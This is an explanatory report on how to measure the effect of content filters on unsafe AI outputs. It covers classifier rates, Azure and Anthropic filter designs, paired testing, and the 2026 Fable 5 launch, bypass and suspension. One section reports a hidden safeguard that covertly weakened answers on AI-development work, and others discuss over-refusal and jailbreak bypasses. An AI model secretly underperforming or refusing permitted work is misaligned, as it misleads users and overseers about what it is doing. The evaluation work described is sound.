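# Measuring how well content filters reduce unsafe AI outputs

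## What is a content filter, and what counts as its effect?

A content filter screens the text passing between a user and an AI language model. It consists of a classifier and a rule for acting on the classifier's output. The classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes in a text and returns a label, such as "violence, medium severity", or a score, such as an estimated probability that the text breaks a policy. Some filters screen prompts (what the user writes), some screen completions (what the model writes back), and many screen both. The language model behind the filter is called the guarded model.

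Operators install filters to keep unsafe outputs from users. An unsafe output is a completion that breaks a stated written policy, as judged by a stated method. How many unsafe outputs a filter stops depends on how accurate its classifier is, when in the exchange it acts, which verdicts it is set to act on, and how many of the same requests the model would have refused without the filter.

### One exchange, step by step

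The filter that comes with the language models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, is a convenient example because Microsoft publicly documents how it works. (The current documentation mostly uses the newer name, "guardrails".) According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the system runs both the prompt and the completion through a set of classification models. The main ones check for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade the severity as safe, low, medium or high. In Microsoft's examples, "You are the bomb!" is safe, violence in fiction that does not glorify it is low, a graphic depiction of death is medium, and propaganda that praises terrorist killings is high. Optional yes-or-no classifiers check for passages of known text or code and for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its safeguards should have stopped.

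The filter acts on text when its grade in any category reaches the threshold for that category. Microsoft sets the default threshold at medium for both prompts and completions, so low-severity text goes through. All customers can change the threshold for each category, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off.

Microsoft's documentation seems to describe the filter's thresholds backwards. Microsoft labels the low threshold "least restrictive" and the high one "most restrictive", but the low threshold is the strictest setting because it flags everything of low severity or above, while the high threshold flags only the most severe material. A customer who wanted the strictest filter and trusted the label would choose the most lenient setting short of turning the filter off. Anyone reporting a measurement of this filter should therefore state what the setting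 flags as well as its name.

Now suppose a user sends a message. The filter grades it before any answer goes back. In a chat, Microsoft applies the four harm categories to the latest user message, so a request that only makes sense in the light of earlier turns reaches the prompt check without them. If the grade meets the threshold, the call fails with an error and the user gets no completion. Otherwise the guarded model writes an answer, and the filter grades that too. When the application asked for the answer in one piece, the filter withholds it and puts a marker in the response to record why. (On rare occasions, with long answers, part of the text gets through.)

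Most chat products stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it, so a filter can only cut an answer off, and how much the user has read by then depends on the filter's mode. By default, Microsoft holds the text in a buffer and releases it in chunks. Customers can instead choose an asynchronous mode without buffering, in which the filter's signal may lag by up to about 1,000 characters. That is a long paragraph, enough for a good part of a set of instructions. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a similar choice between a default mode that scans each chunk before sending it, which adds some delay, and an asynchronous mode. The user may therefore have read part of an answer that the log records as filtered, so a measurement needs a rule for counting answers that the filter stopped partway.

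Besides blocking or cutting off text, a filter can annotate it or reroute the request. On Azure, a customer can set a control on a model to "annotate", so that the filter reports its verdict but still delivers the text. This helps with measurement because it allows a shadow deployment, which means running a filter on live traffic and recording its verdicts without acting on them. Anthropic, an AI company, uses rerouting. It runs classifiers on every user request to its Claude Fable models, and most requests that the classifiers block may get an answer from a less capable model instead. Some, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning, get no answer from either model. Rerouting gives the measurer an extra completion to judge, because the flagged request still gets an answer.

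If Azure's filtering system is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without filtering, and the only sign is an error message in an otherwise successful response. Microsoft advises developers to check for this message. An evaluation script that skips the check will count unfiltered answers as having passed the filter.

Content filters now also apply to agents, systems in which a model calls other software to carry out a task. In addition to the user's input and the final output, Azure can screen what an agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns. These extra checks are still in preview and run only if the customer configures them. An agent's filter settings completely override those of its underlying model, so a measurement made on the model may not hold for an agent built on it.

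### What the classifier reads

An input classifier reads only the prompt, an output classifier reads only the completion, and an exchange classifier reads both. A lot of text is harmful or harmless only in context. For example, a harmful answer written in code words can look harmless without the prompt that defines them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic moved from the first two types to the third. The company's earlier system, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2025), paired an input classifier with an output classifier. The newer exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone. Then, as the guarded model writes, the classifier scores the growing answer in batches of tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one at a time), using the prompt as context, and can stop the answer at any point.

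To compare the two designs, Anthropic paid people to break them. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on an input-plus-output system and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate was roughly half as high, though this is based on only 2 vulnerabilities. The two systems also guarded different models, but the researchers thought this made little difference. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

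A working filter often runs several classifiers in sequence to save compute. In Anthropic's later version, a linear probe, which is a classifier that needs very little compute, scores every exchange using the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers the model already computes as it generates text. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate, more accurate classifier, and the system combines the two scores into a final one. During a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Counting every escalation as a block would therefore overstate the filter's blocking rate about a hundredfold.

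### The filter and the model's own refusals

Developers also train models to decline certain requests. Users can hardly tell these refusals from a filter's intervention. Anthropic notes that when its classifiers are overcautious, people experience this as the model refusing to respond. Anyone measuring the filter has to separate the two, because the guarded model writes a trained refusal itself and would still do so with the filter off. In Azure's logs, a filtered completion carries the filter's marker, while a refusal ends like any other answer.

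Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* places training in the model layer and the content filter in a separate layer, the safety system. A third layer, the application, includes the developer's standing instructions to the model, which can also make it more cautious. A fall in unsafe outputs after a launch might come from any of these layers. If a company adds a filter, updates the model and rewrites the instructions in the same week, it cannot tell afterwards which change caused the fall.

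The unsafe-output rate is the share of exchanges in which an unsafe output reaches the user. A filter's own contribution, called its marginal effect, is how much it lowers this rate beyond what the guarded model's refusals already do.

### Four outcomes and five rates

Every item that a filter examines is either unsafe or harmless, and the filter either flags it or lets it pass, so there are four possible outcomes. The table uses invented numbers for a filter that examines a million exchanges, a thousand of which are unsafe.

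| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Caught: 900 | Missed: 100 |
| Harmless | Wrongly blocked: 999 | Rightly passed: 998,001 |

The basic rates all come from these four cells:

- Recall is the share of unsafe items that the filter flags: 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The rest are misses.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags: 999 of 999,000, or 0.1%.
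- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact unsafe: 900 of 1,899, or about 47%.
- Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of all traffic that is unsafe: here 0.1%.
- The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the filter flags, rightly or wrongly: 1,899 in a million, or about 0.19%.

A filter's precision, the share of flagged items that are unsafe, means little unless the prevalence of unsafe items is reported with it. In a million exchanges of which 1,000 are unsafe, a filter with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of one in a thousand blocks 900 unsafe exchanges and 999 harmless ones, so more than half of what it blocks is harmless. On a test set of 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 harmless items, the same filter flags 900 unsafe items and 1 harmless one, for a precision of 99.9%.

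The flag rate is the one rate that an operator can read straight off the logs, and it is the hardest to interpret, because it mixes the others:

flag rate = (recall × prevalence) + (false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

If the flag rate doubles, there may be more unsafe traffic, or the filter may be catching more of it or raising more false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found a flag rate of 0.05%, so even if every flag was a mistake, the filter wrongly flagged only about one harmless exchange in 2,000. But that rate doesn't show how much unsafe traffic the filter missed, since a filter that flagged nothing would have a flag rate of zero. All the other rates require a judge, the person or model that labels items as safe or unsafe for the measurement. The missed cell takes the most work to fill, because the judge has to label traffic that the filter let through.

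The counts also depend on whether the judge labels prompts or completions. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, the filter flags the prompt, and the guarded model declines. The flag counts as a catch if the judge labels prompts, because the prompt is unsafe, but as a false positive if the judge labels completions, because the refusal is harmless. The counts depend on the filter's threshold too. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* on Azure AI Content Safety, the service that supplies the Azure filter's classifiers, gives "you are an idiot" as an example of a correct detection, graded as low-severity hate. The Azure filter's default threshold is medium, so it lets a sentence with that grade through even when the classifier has graded it correctly.

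A filter may wrongly block some items by design. When Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5, it set the classifiers to trigger on some requests it knew were likely benign, so that only requests that looked very clearly safe would get through. A stricter threshold catches more unsafe requests but also blocks more benign ones, so choosing a threshold means deciding how many false positives to accept.

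### Three things that people call effectiveness

A vendor, an operator and a regulator may mean different things when they ask whether a filter is effective. The vendor may mean the classifier's accuracy on a test set, measured by its recall and false-positive rate on labelled items. The operator is more likely to mean how much the filter reduces the whole system's unsafe-output rate. A regulator or a parent presumably cares about how much it reduces harm in the world.

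A filter's accuracy on a test set does not measure how much it reduces unsafe outputs, mainly because the model it guards already refuses some unsafe requests. For example, a model without a filter might refuse 950 of 1,000 unsafe requests and give unsafe answers to the other 50. An input classifier with 90% recall would flag 900 of the 1,000. If its errors are independent of the model's, it will catch about 45 of the 50 requests that the model would have answered unsafely. But a request worded oddly enough to get past the model's training may well get past the classifier for the same reason. In the worst case, all 900 flags fall on requests the model would have refused anyway, and the filter prevents no unsafe outputs. In the best case, it catches all 50. With the same 90% recall, the marginal effect can therefore be anywhere from zero to five percentage points. Running the same prompts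 with the filter off and then on measures the actual effect.

This kind of overlap occurs in practice, at least between classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their probe and their external classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts. The probe agreed less with a small external classifier than two external classifiers agreed with each other. Pairing the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two external ones, even though the external pair used more compute. How much a safeguard adds depends on whether it fails on the same inputs as the safeguards already in place, which a single classifier's accuracy score doesn't measure.

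Test sets also differ from real traffic. Microsoft writes in its *Transparency Note* that there is "no universally applicable estimate of accuracy" for its classifiers, because performance varies with the customer's use and data. It also warns that accuracy may vary outside the eight languages on which it trained and tested the text classifiers for the four harm categories. A recall figure from English prompts is therefore weak evidence about a service whose users mostly write in Hindi. Classifier tests also don't detect failures such as an outage or a streamed answer that the filter stopped too late.

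Inferring less harm from fewer unsafe outputs is harder still. An unsafe-output rate counts each output once, whether or not anyone acts on it or could have found the same information with a search engine. It may not even distinguish a correct answer from a useless one, which matters because jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% when asked normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues tried. An attacker who gets past the filter with such methods may get instructions that do not work. Anthropic's tests account for this to some extent by counting an answer as harmful only if it meets at least half as many points on a checklist as an answer from a model without safeguards. This is a better proxy for danger than a simple count, but it still assesses only the text, not whether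 anyone uses it to cause harm.

A filter can also do harm that the unsafe-output rate doesn't measure. Microsoft's examples of low-severity self-harm content include a message from someone who has lost a friend, is having thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. At the default threshold, a message with that grade reaches the model. If a customer lowers the threshold to improve safety, the filter blocks the message and the person gets an error. In a count of unsafe outputs, that change can only look neutral or good.

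The measures Microsoft offers its customers cover the filter and its outputs, but not the effect on people outside the system. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists accuracy and recall as technical metrics and block rate and block volume as business metrics. The guidance on responsible practice also calls for measuring the frequency and severity of harmful outputs, which addresses the operator's question. Finding out whether people outside the system were better off would take a study that followed them instead of text.

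### Measure, mitigate, measure again

Microsoft's guidance has four stages. The developer first identifies and ranks the harms that a particular application could cause, partly by having testers attack the system. The developer then measures each harm by writing and running many varied prompts likely to produce it, and using written definitions to count the harmful outputs. In the third stage, the developer mitigates the harms with filters and other tools, then repeats the measurement to see whether the mitigation worked. The last stage is operation, which includes a gradual launch, a plan for rolling the system back and channels for users to report problems.

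Repeating the measurement is necessary to show the filter's effect, because a single measurement with the filter running gives the rate of unsafe outputs but not what the rate would have been without the filter. Microsoft recommends measuring by hand at first, on a small set of priority problems, and automating later, with periodic spot checks on the automated judge. For its classifiers, it suggests that a customer might begin with 50 items per category. A sample that small will reveal little beyond gross faults, since a filter that catches all 50 unsafe items in a random sample could still be missing around 6% of such items.

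Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes how the company followed the cycle with MAI-Image-1, a text-to-image model. Testers first ran the model without external filters and found that it could produce a limited set of harmful images, especially in response to jailbreaks. The team then switched on filters for prompts and images and tested again with its own adversarial prompts. A few doubtful cases got through, so the team added more detectors. It then ran the improved system against a public benchmark, where the system blocked further images.

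A final review of child safety found a minor risk that the model would add children to scenes where the prompt had only implied them, such as people jumping on a trampoline. The team adjusted the filter's sensitivity threshold and accepted that it would also block some harmless images. Microsoft describes the results of these rounds in phrases such as "strong baseline performance" and gives no unsafe-output rate for the model with or without the filters, so outsiders cannot calculate the filters' marginal effect from its account.

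## Why measure a filter's effect instead of assuming it?

Companies release models, set thresholds and answer to governments based on what they believe their filters stop. If a filter stops less than its operator thinks, dangerous answers reach users, and if it stops too much, people with ordinary questions get a worse product. In June 2026, the filter on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 drew both complaints within four days of its launch.

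### Decisions that need a number

The largest decision is whether to release a model at all. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey of current practice by the research organisation GovAI, describes pre-release evaluations as informing both the conditions of release and the design of the safeguards. Sometimes the case for release depends largely on the filter. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted partners can use Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test results published with the model, gives an idea of what the filter holds back. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in 245 of 250 trials on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine.

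Anthropic justifies giving the public the same model on the grounds that Fable's classifiers fired consistently on every test of cyber capability. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion depends on how accurately the filter's effect was measured. When the classifiers miss a harmful request, it reaches the model that wrote the 245 exploits, and the only remaining safeguards are that model's training to refuse and whatever Anthropic's other monitoring catches.

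Operators also have to choose a threshold. Suppose that a classifier's score is a well-calibrated probability *p*, so that about 2% of the exchanges it scores at 2% really are unsafe. Let *M* be the harm from letting an unsafe exchange through and *F* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking an exchange then costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average, and letting it through costs *p* × *M*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

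*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should block anything with a score above one in a thousand, even though 999 of every 1,000 exchanges at that score are harmless. Nobody can measure *M* for a cyberattack that hasn't happened, so choosing a threshold is partly a value judgement. But an operator who hasn't measured the filter doesn't know how the current threshold trades misses against false alarms, or whether the scores match the actual rates of harm.

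A company choosing between two filters faces the same trade-off. Suppose two hypothetical filters each screen a million exchanges, a thousand of them unsafe. Filter A has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, while Filter B has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Filter A catches 50 more unsafe exchanges but wrongly blocks 8,991 more harmless ones, about 180 for each extra catch. A's benefit is even smaller if the guarded model would have refused most of those 50 requests anyway. A buyer who compares only the advertised recall will pick A without noticing either problem.

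Operators also need measurements when someone shows that a filter let a dangerous request through, because they have to decide whether to retrain the classifier, withdraw the model or do nothing. A single bypass proves only that recall is below 100%, which the operator presumably already knew. To judge how serious it is, the operator needs to know how often the method works, what else it works on, and whether the answers help an attacker who already has other tools. The operator must also inform users and governments, who will base their own decisions on what they hear.

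### Fable 5 from launch to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which was available to a small group of partners. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one. When a classifier fired, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it had tuned the classifiers to be stricter than ideal and that they would catch some harmless requests. It said the classifiers affected under 5% of sessions.

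Anthropic had tested the filter before release. In cyber evaluations that involved no attempt to evade the safeguards, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws, without producing a universal jailbreak (one that works on most harmful requests in a domain). The company disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute did make progress towards one in a brief test.

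The first dispute was about a safeguard that users couldn't see. Fortune (2026) reported that a backlash began within hours over a paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page system card. When the model detected work on building advanced AI models, it would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, called a model that does this "categorically misaligned". He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it had for the other domains.

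Anthropic gave way the next evening and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted, the company apologised and explained why it had originally hidden the safeguard. It said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand users' probing, while a hidden one could be aimed more narrowly and shipped quickly with very few false positives. Outsiders would have had a hard time checking this, though it may be true. Users can at least count the interruptions when the fallback is visible, but with a hidden safeguard they can't tell whether a weak answer came from the filter or the model.

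Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, three days after the launch. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred access by any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

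### The comparison with weaker models, and the new classifier

Anthropic responded by testing whether less capable models could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It said many could, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. For the single exploit demonstration, Anthropic said every other model it tested produced the same result as Fable 5, and it named eight, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

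Comparing weaker models in this way measures how much an attacker gains when the filter fails, which a recall figure leaves out. By this test, Amazon's bypass gave an attacker only what several public models would also have supplied. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, and it didn't state in its announcement how many attempts each model had or how much help the prompts gave. The prompts matter because a flaw is easier to find when someone has already pointed to the right piece of code.

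Anthropic also trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the report, and announced that it stopped the specific technique in over 99% of cases. It wrote that in the remaining cases the model may provide information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% is a recall figure for one technique, and the company did not publish the size of the test or the method. Even with no misses, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts to rule out a miss rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Light rewordings of the same prompt are not independent, so 300 of them would be much weaker evidence.

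Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it didn't give a rate. The only public figure was for the improvement, on one narrow test, so nobody outside the company could work out how many programmers the filter interrupted for each attack it stopped.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly three weeks after it was suspended. Tom's Hardware reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to explain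 the suspension as a judgement on the whole filter.

### Agreement on the failure, disagreement on its importance

Nobody involved seems to have disputed that Amazon's technique got past the filter, but they disagreed about how much it mattered. *Anthropic Says US Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a news report from the day after the order, quotes the company calling the directive a "misunderstanding" and the bypass "narrow" and "non-universal". Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard across the industry could halt all new releases by frontier developers. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, a rule requiring suspension after any bypass would eventually lead to the suspension of every model.

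The government's reasoning is harder to assess because, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for it. Still, there is a reasonable case for alarm. Fable 5 was safe to release only if the filter kept Mythos-level hacking skills away from the public, and outside researchers had got around the filter within days. The comparison with weaker models covered the flaws that Amazon happened to report, but a method that gets the model to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones.

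A tester could help resolve this disagreement by collecting tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't, trying Amazon's technique on each of them with Fable 5, and counting how many succeed. A count near zero would support Anthropic's description of the bypass as minor. Anthropic said the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it published results only for the reported vulnerabilities, which weaker models could also find.

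Whether a bypass counted as a failure of the filter also depended on a comparison between models. The aim of Anthropic's published policy for Fable 5 was to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. The policy classed the discovery of easier ones as low-risk, though the filter still blocked a large fraction of those requests to leave a safety margin. Under that policy, Amazon's researchers had bypassed the filter only for requests in the safety margin, not for the discoveries it was meant to block. The classification will change over time even if the filter doesn't, because several models may be able to find by December a flaw that only one could find in June.

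Anthropic wrote that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had none for when to act. It has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A shared scale would have forced each side in the argument about Fable 5 to state which fact it was relying on, though it would not have made them agree.

### The cost to legitimate users

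The government worried that the filter let too much through, but many users complained that it was too strict. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch. The filter sent the question to the weaker model, though by the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. The newsletter judged the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

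Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told the news site Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, in part because of these interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the interventions as a major criticism from developers. The filter also made it harder for outsiders to evaluate the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

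Not every critic wanted the filters removed. Lambert found them sensitive and potentially frustrating, but he thought Anthropic was within its rights to impose the visible ones on cybersecurity and biology, and "intellectually consistent" in doing so. The anger in Interconnects was about the hidden weakening of answers.

In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic defended its decision to launch the model with a crude filter that blocked almost all biology queries. It said that refining the classifier first would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. It also argued that harmful and beneficial biology can look alike. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. A state weapons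 programme could describe its work in similar terms. Anthropic reasoned that many small frustrations are acceptable when one mistake could be catastrophic.

That argument is the threshold formula in words, with a very large *M*. It's a respectable argument, but whether it justified this filter depends on how many frustrations the filter caused and for whom. The launch figure of under 5% of sessions doesn't help much, because it combines correct and mistaken interventions, as a flag rate does, and averages over all users. If the filter blocks almost all biology, it may interrupt a biology student daily without ever affecting a copywriter.

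The unit of measurement also matters. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on a personal blog, points out that a *session* can mean one question in a chat or a job in which an agent works for hours. If the filter flags one call in a thousand, independently each time, a user who sends one message has a 0.1% chance of an interruption, while an agent that makes 200 calls has about an 18% chance. Anthropic sells Fable 5 largely for long jobs, so the customers with the most reason to buy it were probably the most exposed to the filter.

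### What a fall of 60% measures

Anthropic loosened the filter in two steps. On 7 August it announced a new biology classifier that, in its own tests, cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. It had rewritten the rules that define what the classifier should block, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. After the change, questions about symptoms and lab results mostly went through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

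The second step came with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect an average of around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards than under the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Elsewhere, the announcement gives the figure as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different quantity. If the old filter intervened ten times in a hundred sessions, eight of them wrongly, a 60% fall would leave four interventions. If those four included both correct ones, false positives would have fallen from eight to two, or by 75%. The two percentages match only if correct interventions fell by the same proportion or were already very rare.

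Part of the fall also came from a change in what the filter is meant to block. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but it still may not write exploits or search compiled programs, the machine-readable form that attackers more often have to work with. When Anthropic permits a class of requests, interventions go down even if the classifier is no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Some requests that the filter was right to block under the June policy would be wrong to block in September.

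The Anthropic system card does contain evidence that the filter got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer purely defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, while its classifiers still saturated the company's test of harmful requests, meaning that the test had become too easy to reveal any weakness. Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive work than Claude Opus 5, which is less capable at hacking, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the more dangerous model. The filter probably did become more accurate, but the 60% doesn't measure the size of that improvement.

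The policy change also makes the events of June look odd. The main thing Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do was find software vulnerabilities. Less than three months later, Anthropic offered a more capable model that does this for anyone, at least in source code.

### What the rules require

The order that took Fable 5 offline was an export control, and Anthropic's description of it includes no standard for the filter to meet. Laws that cover safeguards mostly require developers to assess them and disclose the results, without setting a rate that a filter must achieve. Anthropic says two such regimes apply to its models, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

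The code is based on the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate the model, conduct and document adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate the risks. Signing the code is voluntary and is one way to demonstrate compliance. Under its safety and security chapter, as published in July 2025, signatories commit to safety mitigations that are appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. The chapter lists filtering inputs and outputs as a possible mitigation. Signatories also report to the EU's AI Office on the mitigations they use, how these meet the standard, and their limitations. A developer therefore needs evidence of how its filter performs under attack, but the chapter doesn't specify how much robustness is sufficient.

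California's law, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer reviews the adequacy of its mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model, and how it uses third parties to assess how well those mitigations work. These duties concern catastrophic risks, so they don't cover a filter that blocks too many harmless requests, such as homework questions.

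At the federal level, Anthropic's commitments after the suspension were voluntary. It promised designated government partners early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that others can test them independently. Anthropic wants strong regulation to require such arrangements of every frontier developer. If these arrangements had been in place in early June, officials could have tried an attack like Amazon's themselves before the launch and had time to check whether a weaker model could do the same.

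## How much does a filter reduce unsafe outputs?

A paired test measures a filter's marginal effect by running the same prompts through the same model with the filter off and on, then comparing the rates of unsafe outputs.

### How a paired test works

The test has five steps:

1. Fix the prompts, the version of the guarded model, its instructions and sampling settings, the written policy and the judge.
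2. Run every prompt with the filter off and save the outputs.
3. Have the judge label each output as safe or unsafe without seeing the filter's verdicts.
4. Run the filter on the saved prompts, the saved outputs or both, depending on what it screens, and mark what it would have blocked.
5. Compare the unsafe-output rates before and after the blocks.

A customer who can't switch the filter off may be able to get the same data from a setting like Azure's "annotate".

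If the two conditions run on different days, other changes can affect the result. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied filters on models that read both text and images. When they collected results for the same conditions at different times, the figures drifted by up to 10 percentage points, a larger change than some filters produce.

The filter also has to read exactly what it would read in real use. With jailbreaks, a test set may store both the plain harmful request and the disguised version an attacker would send, so a tester can easily give the filter the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this mistake. They put a text filter called WildGuard in front of two models and tested two kinds of disguise, with 100 prompts for each combination. Without the filter, the attacks succeeded 39% to 60% of the time. Success fell to 1% when the filter read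 the plain requests, an apparent benefit of 38 to 59 percentage points, but the benefit was only 9 to 20 points when it read what the attacker had actually sent.

A deployed filter never receives the plain request, so the larger figure describes a situation that can't occur. Zhang and colleagues found that a widely used benchmark of image jailbreaks stores both versions of each request side by side without labeling them. They found no other published result inflated by testing a filter on the plain version, but even a careful tester could easily make this mistake.

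### A filter with 90% recall that halves unsafe outputs

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 harmful prompts with the filter off. The model refuses 880 and answers 120 unsafely, an unsafe-output rate of 12%. The tester then applies an input filter, which flags 900 of the prompts.

| | Filter flags the prompt | Filter lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 840 | 40 | 880 |
| Model answers unsafely | 60 | 60 | 120 |
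| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The filter's recall is 90%, but 840 of its 900 flags fall on prompts the model would have refused anyway. It stops only 60 of the 120 unsafe answers, so the unsafe-output rate falls from 12% to 6%.

The absolute reduction is 6 percentage points and the relative reduction is 50%. A report should give both, along with the starting rate. A filter that lowered the rate from 0.2% to 0.1% would also halve unsafe outputs, but it would prevent only one per 1,000 harmful prompts. Every prompt in the test is harmful, so these figures are not rates for ordinary traffic.

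For a filter that only blocks, the relative reduction equals its recall on the requests the model would answer unsafely. In the example, the filter catches 95% of the prompts the model refuses (840 of 880) and 50% of those it answers (60 of 120). The advertised 90% is a weighted average of the two, close to 95% only because the model refuses most of the test set. Adding more prompts that the model always refuses could raise the advertised recall without changing how many unsafe outputs the filter stops.

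### Saved outputs or new ones

Instead of replaying saved outputs, a tester can run all the prompts again with the filter on. This adds noise, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and may refuse a prompt in one run and answer it in the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) describes an experiment with 876 harmful prompts on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta. The researchers ran each prompt under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how random the word choice is. For 32% of the prompts, the response changed at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance.

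*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this *prediction noise*, which comes from generating different answers to the same question, from *data noise*, which comes from picking one set of questions over another equally good one. The total variance is the sum of the two. Pairing reduces the data noise because both conditions use the same easy and hard prompts. Replaying saved outputs also removes the prediction noise from the comparison because both conditions use the same answers.

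In the worked example, suppose the tester generates new outputs for the second run. By chance, 40 of the 120 prompts that first got unsafe answers now get refusals, and 40 others change from refusals to unsafe answers. A filter that stops half of the unsafe outputs still leaves 60, but now 80 prompts seem to improve and 20 seem to get worse. The estimated effect is still 6 points, but the margin of error grows from about 1.5 points to 1.9, and the tester would need roughly 70% more prompts to bring it back down.

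The noise matters most when the filter does little. A filter that blocks nothing has a measured effect of exactly zero on replay, but with new outputs it could easily seem to raise or lower the rate of unsafe outputs by a percentage point. This probably happened when Zhang and colleagues gave a model called Pixtral harmful requests as images of text. Pixtral answered 60% of them harmfully without a filter, and 59% and 61% with two text-only filters, which couldn't read the images.

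Replay can't show what happens after a block, though. A user may rephrase the request, and an agent may try another route to the same goal. If the filter reroutes flagged requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic's does, that model might answer a request that the stronger one would have refused.

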